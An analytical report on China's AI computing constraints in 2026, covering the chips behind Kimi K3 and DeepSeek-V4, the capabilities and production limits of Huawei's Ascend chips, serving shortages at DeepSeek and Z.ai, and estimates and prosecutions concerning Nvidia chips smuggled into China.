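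Using low precision does not alone show that a developer was short of chips. Moonshot said it chose the format so that K3 would run on many kinds of hardware. OpenAI, which had far more chips, had used MXFP4 for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

#### The chips behind K3

Moonshot did not name K3's training chips in its launch announcement. Bloomberg reported that the company had used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba disputed the chip type but not the arrangement. A cluster of 20,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in less than six days if it ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster.

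Licensed exports to China can't account for so many H200s, because very few had arrived by July 2026, when Moonshot announced K3. Either the chips were outside mainland China, they arrived without a licence, or Alibaba is right that they were another type.

American officials also linked K3 to Blackwell chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Three unnamed people said that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, according to a summary by OODA Loop. If these reports are accurate, Moonshot got around the chip shortage to train K3, so the model doesn't show what the company could do under it.

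K3's popularity then exposed a shortage of chips for serving users. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because requests over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limit of its cluster. It said it would devote all its computing power to current subscribers while it added more, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* (2026). Moonshot presumably meant only the chips it had already set aside for serving, since otherwise it would have had none left for research.

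Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes the pause to both surging demand and a lack of compute. A sudden rush of users could overwhelm a company in any country. But Moonshot probably had enough money to expand. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had told staff in 2025 that the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and could raise much more from private investors. As at Alibaba, the limit was more likely the supply of chips.

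### Cheap training or a shortage of chips

The published costs of reinforcement learning are small by the standards of the industry:

| Model | H800 chip-hours | Cost at about $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 | $534,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | More than about 266,000 | More than about $530,000 |
| Kimi K2 and K3 | Not published | Not published |

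American laboratories seldom publish comparable figures, but some have described much larger efforts. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, using its cluster of 200,000 chips. Running all those chips for one day would use 4.8 million chip-hours, nearly 19 times the total for M1's entire run. Neither company said how many chip-hours it had used. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two 2026 models that Moonshot acknowledged were stronger than K3.

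DeepSeek's figure of just over 10% is well below the parity with pretraining that xAI described, and DeepSeek's pretraining was itself small. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, but DeepSeek could also have chosen to stop once the models were good enough to release, or to use scarce engineering time elsewhere.

The Chinese papers mainly show that reinforcement learning could be done cheaply. None of the three developers reported ending a run early for lack of chips, and MiniMax spent far less than it had expected. DeepSeek's stronger Speciale variant suggests that more compute would have been useful, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was unable to get it. As with V3, the use of efficient methods says little about whether a chip shortage held the developers back.

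The evidence of a limit on pretraining is better, and includes DeepSeek's admission about V3.2. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's engineers made a similar point about open-weight models in general. They argued that over the previous two years developers had made rapid progress with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but had barely increased the scale of pretraining, with most models still at around a trillion parameters. A developer short of chips has good reason to improve reasoning before scaling up pretraining, since a few hundred H800s were enough to turn an existing model into a strong reasoner, while a much larger base model needed thousands.

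The papers cannot rule out a chip shortage in reinforcement learning, because they describe the runs the companies completed, not the experiments they may have given up. Agent training also made reinforcement learning more expensive between R1 and K3, so the low costs of 2025 are a poor guide to what Moonshot needed in 2026.

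## Huawei chips as a substitute: DeepSeek-V4 and Z.ai's GLM

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. DeepSeek now serves one of its models on the newer Ascend 950. Many articles also report that DeepSeek-V4 was trained on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek is not known to have disclosed this.

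### Speed, memory and energy use

Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, designed for reading prompts, has slower memory than the 950DT, which suits text generation and training. The Ascend figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The GB300 is Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell chip.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
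|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| GB300 | About 5,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

DeepSeek trains with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 950 supports. The 8-bit circuits in its predecessor, the 910C, handle only integers, although the 910C looks faster.

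In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model and a 10,000-token prompt, a 950DT would read the prompt in 1.4 seconds and then generate up to 57 tokens per second. An H20 generates text at the same speed but takes 4.7 seconds to read the prompt. On paper, the 950DT is therefore better than the H20, which Chinese companies were buying in early 2025. The 950PR would generate only 23 tokens per second, which is why Huawei sells it for processing prompts.

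The gap with Nvidia's current chips is much larger and depends on the task. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that one GB300 generates as much text as about three 950DTs but trains models as fast as eight to ten. The gap is wider in training because training relies more on arithmetic and a cluster of weaker chips loses more time to delays and breakdowns. These ratios come from a calculation, not from side-by-side tests.

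DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a private meeting that four Huawei chips could do the work of one Nvidia chip, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He added that Huawei was two years behind. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July 2026. The four-to-one ratio is about right for serving users, if slightly pessimistic about Huawei's chips, but it overstates their performance in training.

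Cunningham also estimated that the newer 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while a 910C uses about three times as much. Liang still expected to write off Huawei chips within three years, compared with five for Nvidia's, because he thought older Huawei chips would use too much electricity to be worth running.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72. The next version, due in late 2026, will join up to 8,192. Epoch AI cautions that chips far apart in such a system have to share connections, so the software must keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

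### Software and the failed training run

Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has had far fewer users to find its faults. In an earlier article, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

In August 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the companies could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on serving.

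Epoch AI repeats this account but does not appear to have independent evidence, so the story still rests on the newspaper's sources. The newspaper did not establish which fault stopped the run, though people in the industry mentioned unstable chips, slow links between chips and poor software. The Ascend chips available at the time also had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format DeepSeek used for V3, so DeepSeek would have had to use a different format.

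The failure is one plausible reason for the delay to R1's successor. Another is that preparing the training data took longer than expected, according to the same report. The failure is also weak evidence about Ascend chips in general, because one company's first attempt can fail for reasons that others later fix.

In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active. Cunningham estimated that its training took 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's did.

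Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950, and Cunningham thinks the most likely candidate is the older Ascend 910B or something similar. He calculated that the training run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan also reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Nobody outside the company can check that claim, but the cluster was large enough to train the model.

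LongCat is good evidence that a Chinese company can pretrain a very large model without Nvidia, but the training took more chips than it would have with Nvidia's H800s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, fewer than 10,000 H800s could have done the same computation in about the same time.

DeepSeek has written much of the missing software itself. Its programmers use TileLang, a language developed by a team at Peking University, so they can write a routine once and adapt it to different chips. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries.

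*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which reports tests of a 950PR, calls Huawei's software "already mature and well developed." A month earlier, Epoch AI had written that CANN, Huawei's software, was years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The two judgements may differ partly because they describe different users. DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite a chip's low-level code, and most companies don't. For DeepSeek at least, Liang told investors that the problem was no longer software but Huawei's production capacity.

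### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make its processors. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia, fits 224 million into the same area with the process for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

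SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. A single defect can ruin a processor, so large ones fail more often. If defects fall at random:

share that work = e^(−chip area ÷ average area per fatal defect)

The two pieces of silicon in a 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and the two in a 950 about 400. SMIC's defect rate is not public, but if there were one fatal defect for every 500 square millimetres, 26% of the 910C's pieces would work, compared with 45% of the 950's. Huawei would then get about 70% more working silicon from the same wafer with the smaller design. That is probably why it made the 950's processor smaller, even though this made it slower.

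Shan and Patel found another sign of manufacturing trouble in the many variants of the 950, which differ in memory size and number of working cores. They think Huawei sorts processors and memory by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so that it can sell chips that miss the intended specification.

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. Before BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was only beginning to produce such memory in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei gets around the shortage:

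| Chip | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which are poor at generating text. Only 240,000 have Chinese HBM, so Huawei's output of its best chip depends on how fast CXMT can expand. The mix of chips is uncertain, but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

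Huawei's 1.5 million chips together have the total processing performance of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 production.

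The comparison with Nvidia's worldwide sales also understates Huawei's importance to Chinese developers, who can't buy most of what Nvidia makes. Huawei's estimated output averages about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales to China between August and October 2026, its best quarter that year, were perhaps 60,000 to 96,000.

In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded what the company could make, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

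#### The Horinger data centre

One of the largest groups of Ascend chips is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs its own data centre. Cottier and Bye estimated in November 2026 that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They counted the cooling units on each building's roof in satellite pictures, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's estimated sales at the time each building opened to work out which chips were inside, arriving at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Since every step adds uncertainty, their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

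Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the computers' power use at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip in a standard server with eight H100s. Because China has plenty of electricity, the extra consumption mainly raises costs and does less to limit the site's size. A fourth building should bring the total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December.

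Horinger is nevertheless big enough to pretrain the models that Chinese developers have been releasing. At the training speeds Cunningham assumes for Ascends, its chips could do the computation for LongCat's pretraining in one to four weeks. But Huawei's customers presumably share the site, and a developer also needs chips for experiments. American companies with far larger sites can run more experiments and train larger models.

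### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rule of thumb gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times V3's total and almost the same as LongCat's. At the speed of the V3 run, training V4-Pro on the same 2,048 H800s would have taken about 160 days, and V4-Flash another 41. DeepSeek therefore either ran its old cluster for more than half a year or, more likely, had a larger or faster one.

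Both models can handle a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for V3.2. With ordinary attention, the key-value cache for that many tokens would fill the memory of several chips. DeepSeek shrank the cache by merging the entries for neighbouring tokens. Merging every four entries into one, for example, would reduce a million entries to 250,000.

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One merges each small group of tokens into a single entry, then uses an indexer like V3.2's to select the most relevant entries. The other merges much larger groups, which leaves so few entries that the model can attend to all of them. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

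With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to generate each token, and its cache is 10% as large. If V3.2 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, as V3 does, its cache would take up 70 gigabytes and V4-Pro's about 7. If other chips held the weights, one 950DT could hold the cache for at most two such conversations with V3.2, or about twenty with V4-Pro. The gain is largest for long texts, and for a short question V4-Pro should need more computation than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters.

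#### Links between chips

V4 also suits Ascend chips because it doesn't need especially fast links for their speed. Like V3, it sends each token's data to experts on other chips. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next are arriving. For V4-Pro, the transfers stay hidden behind the calculation as long as

arithmetic speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

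An Ascend 950 running at its peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second. Each chip in Huawei's newest system can send up to 1,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast and needs about 814 gigabytes per second, close to the 900 Nvidia provides. A weak processor with fast links is therefore a reasonable match for this design, as long as there are enough connections between distant chips.

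DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast and some tasks, such as reinforcement-learning rollouts, up to 1.96 times as fast. At launch, DeepSeek published the code only for the Nvidia version.

### Which chips trained V4

These tests show that DeepSeek had prepared V4 to run on Ascend chips, but they do not show that it had trained the model on them. Other facts behind the claim don't show this either. Huawei announced that its whole Ascend SuperNode range could run V4, and the South China Morning Post reported that the announcement referred to inference. TrendForce, a market research firm, also mentions training software for Ascend systems, but that software is meant for customers to fine-tune the finished model.

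A Huawei-led team also adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. This was post-training by a team outside DeepSeek (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). It happened after DeepSeek published the weights, so it is not evidence of how DeepSeek produced them.

The best evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4 is a Reuters report, cited by Cunningham, that it did so for part of the training. Huawei did not specify which part. Reinforcement learning is the most natural candidate, because Ascend chips are relatively good at generating text. Cunningham concludes that the public evidence does not establish that V4 was pretrained on Huawei hardware.

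Liang's comments to investors make it even less likely that DeepSeek had already pretrained its flagship on Ascends. He said that DeepSeek wanted to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

Liang also said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that most of it had arrived within the previous month or two. That was probably too late for V4's pretraining. In another account of the meeting, Jiemian News's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he said that a lack of compute had stopped DeepSeek from training larger models.

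He told the investors that DeepSeek would need an estimated 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, which he thought had about 800 billion active parameters. At Cunningham's ratio for training, it would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei was expected to make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, for all its customers.

Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to tell investors that more chips would produce better models. But he was speaking in private, and he also said he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price. A shortage of supply would mean that investors' money might go unspent, so it would have been odd to emphasise one if the company had only lacked money.

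### Serving V4 with too few chips

When DeepSeek launched V4, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. It expected the shortage to ease in the second half of 2026, when Huawei would ship Ascend 950 systems in quantity. The warning is strong evidence of a shortage, because a company gains little from telling customers that access to its best model will be limited. It also shows that DeepSeek was counting on Huawei, rather than Nvidia, for more compute.

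According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimated that these chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, including prompts, if they served only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they served mostly V4-Flash. He estimated demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, based on DeepSeek's revenue and prices. Once in operation, the allocation could meet that demand if most customers used the smaller V4-Flash, but perhaps not if they all wanted V4-Pro.

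DeepSeek announced a price rise on August 13 and applied it from August 17, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). One would expect a company short of chips to raise prices, but Liang had told investors that customers would use nearly as many tokens if the price doubled. If he was right, the rise would have increased revenue without freeing many chips. By December, DeepSeek also had an off-peak price. Charging less at quiet times can move some work away from the busiest hours, when a shortage does the most harm.

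On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, an updated version of the smaller model. It released the software and some measurements from two hours of operation, which TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and the rest of the answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

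The first token came so quickly because the chips had already processed most of the text. An agent resends its whole history with each request, and 凤凰网 reported that the software had cached 97.2% of the average prompt. Only about 2,800 tokens per request were new. A 950DT can process 26,000 new tokens per second, so without the cache the average prompt would take one chip almost four seconds.

These are DeepSeek's own figures for the system it was promoting, and it didn't disclose how many Ascend chips it used or what share of its traffic they carried. The figures also cover only the smaller model, not V4-Pro, whose throughput was the problem in April. Still, 138 tokens per second is fast, and DeepSeek published the code so that others can test the claim. The software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

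DeepSeek also reported that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, a chip would earn back its cost in about seven weeks if it were always this busy. No service is that busy at night, and the seven-week estimate leaves out networks, buildings and electricity. Even so, the return is high enough that DeepSeek would presumably buy more Ascends if Huawei could deliver them.

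### Z.ai and the GLM models

Z.ai has had more reason than DeepSeek to use Chinese chips. In January 2025 BIS put the company on the Entity List, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's armed forces. Z.ai disputed this. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell it almost any American technology, including H20s, which other Chinese companies could buy freely for another three months. Z.ai could still use the chips it already had and rent computing power from others.

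Z.ai had worked with Ascend chips before the listing. In 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University and Z.ai trained CodeGeeX, a programming model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,536 of Huawei's original Ascend 910s. Training on 850 billion tokens took about 6.6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. The run shows that Ascends could already train a language model, but at a scale where slow links and occasional breakdowns do far less damage.

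In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image-generation model. The company said it ran the whole training process on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, using Huawei's training software. This is the clearest case of a GLM model trained on Chinese chips. But GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters, and Z.ai did not say how many chips it used, so the model is weak evidence that Huawei's chips can train a flagship language model.

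The flagship, GLM-5, followed in February 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. That took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as V3 and 70% as many as V4-Pro. According to Z.ai's launch material, the company had adapted the model to run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese makers. As with V4, many articles treat this evidence about serving the model as evidence about training it, and describe GLM-5 as trained entirely on Ascend chips.

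Whatever chips Z.ai used, the Entity List did not prevent it from training a model with twice V3's compute a year after the listing. The company had more visible trouble serving its customers. The release of GLM-4.7 attracted a rush of programmers, and users complained of slow responses in the afternoons, when demand was highest. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level.

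GLM-5 made the shortage worse. Z.ai said limited computing capacity forced it to release the model gradually, starting with subscribers to its most expensive plan. Each request to GLM-5 also used more of a subscriber's allowance than a request to GLM-4.7. Around the same time, Z.ai raised the price of its coding plans by at least 30%.

Cheap subscriptions probably caused part of the problem, since Z.ai had offered its basic plan for as little as $3 a month. But it had just raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, so it had money to expand. Although GLM-5 could run on several makes of Chinese chip, Z.ai evidently could not get enough of them in time to avoid turning customers away.

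## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Under the US controls, smuggling means moving restricted chips into China without the required licence. Stockpiling before a ban is legal, so High-Flyer's purchase of A100s in 2021 was not smuggling. Renting chips abroad is not smuggling either, because the hardware never enters China. The fund manager Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that a chip in Malaysia could be there "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Shortly afterwards, the November 2026 rule restricted such rentals.

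Selling the chips in China is legal under Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so traders advertise them openly. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, describes advertisements for H100s, H200s and B200s on Chinese social media. One distributor said there was "no shortage".

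The trade grew quickly. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed from what it called limited information that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands (CNAS 2023). BIS banned the H800 that month. Industry sources told Gregory Allen that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, according to his *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025.

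### American prosecutions

Everything in this table except the guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global is an allegation. The chip counts for ALX Solutions and the Supermicro case come from Epoch AI.

| Defendants | Chips | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Two people linked to ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged August 2025 |
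| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s shipped; H100s and H200s stopped | More than $3.8 million in payments | Charged November 2025 |
| Yuan and Gong | H100s and H200s | Part of the Hsu investigation | Charged by December 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Supermicro case) | About 80,000, half of them B200s | $2.5 billion | Charged March 2026 |
| English, Zheng and Kelly | 600 servers with restricted chips | About $170 million for 750 servers, never delivered | Charged 2026 |

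Hsu and his Texas company exported or tried to export their chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice. The Dallas Express reported that they received more than $50 million from China and that investigators seized over $50 million in hardware and cash. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, $160 million would buy 4,000 to 6,400 chips, so more than half may never have reached China.

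According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, with conspiring to violate export law, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Prosecutors announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Wire China pointed out that many of the chips in the case were of a type the government was about to license.

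In the far larger Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that three men involved with the Californian server maker conspired to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. One of them, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when The Washington Times (2026) reported the charges. An intermediary company allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them on through brokers. But according to Epoch AI, the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025.

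Several of the alleged routes ran through Southeast Asia. In the case against Ho and three others, the chips went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), an official accuses the four of falsifying paperwork and creating fake contracts. Prosecutors say investigators stopped two further shipments, which AllMind describes as ten supercomputers containing H100s and a batch of 50 H200s.

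English, Zheng and Kelly allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers, but their orders had fallen through by February 2024. Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. After the ALX arrests, Nvidia called smuggling a "nonstarter", according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Hsu's guilty plea shows that that claim was too strong, although the failed Thai orders show that the company's checks sometimes work.

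### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover. Researchers estimate the rest with simulations that repeatedly draw random values for each uncertain quantity and record the range of results.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities of chips from manufacturers and send some of them to China. The weakest inputs are the number of such companies and the size of their orders, both inferred from a few press investigations.

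CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these data unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.3.

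Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. The first starts from the publicly alleged cases:

smuggled chips ≈ chips from known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Using average discounts, Epoch AI reduced this to roughly 150,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. If 25% of all smuggling becomes known, the total smuggled is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if the share is 10%, and about 190,000 if it is 80%.

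The weakest assumption in Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggled chips that becomes publicly known. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Two cases also make up nearly 90% of the 282,000 chips in its list. One is the Supermicro case, and the other involves 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, imported but that did not appear in Nvidia's inventory of its sites. Neither allegation had been proved when Epoch AI published its estimate, and Megaspeed's missing chips may never have gone to China.

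The second calculation starts from the number of sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. A simplified version using the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) gives 75 sellers with about 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thought that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, so the estimate for all smuggled chips is 144,000. The result depends heavily on the number of chips per seller, because the upper limit of that range is almost 60 times the lower.

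An estimate by ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria falls between those of CNAS and Epoch AI:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of the V3 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 50 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 220 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 320 |

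The last column divides each estimate by the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, since an H800 counts as one H100-equivalent. Even the low end of CNAS's range would fill six clusters of that size if one developer had all the chips.

The three estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method for its second calculation. All three also rely on many of the same news reports, so an error in those reports would affect every estimate.

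Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia alone, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently.

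Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so it is fair in global terms to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as Nvidia did according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But the estimate is also about a third of China's AI computing power, and three times the processing power of all the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 ban.

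### What smuggled chips cost besides money

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and one broker sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. A well-funded developer could afford these prices but would have more trouble turning the chips into a reliable cluster.

Nvidia does not service diverted chips, so their owners cannot return failed ones under warranty. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a cluster of 2,048 would lose about two a week. Independent repair shops in China fix some failed chips with parts salvaged from dead boards, as Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes.

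Another drawback of smuggled chips is that their owner can hardly ask Nvidia's engineers for help. Nvidia helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, which DeepSeek could own legally, according to a letter from the Republican congressman John Moolenaar described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). But a team as skilled as DeepSeek's would need such help less than most.

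Pretraining is especially difficult with smuggled chips bought in small lots. In 2024 many sellers offered only dozens of chips a month, and one told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At 300 per order, a developer would need seven orders to match the cluster used to train DeepSeek-V3. The servers might come from several manufacturers and have different network equipment, and in pretraining the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest. A few hundred chips are more useful for serving users or for a reinforcement learning run like R1's, which needed only 512.

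One seller described a single order for 2,000 chips, and the alleged Supermicro scheme moved tens of thousands, but large orders attract attention. The $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. According to Allen, smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

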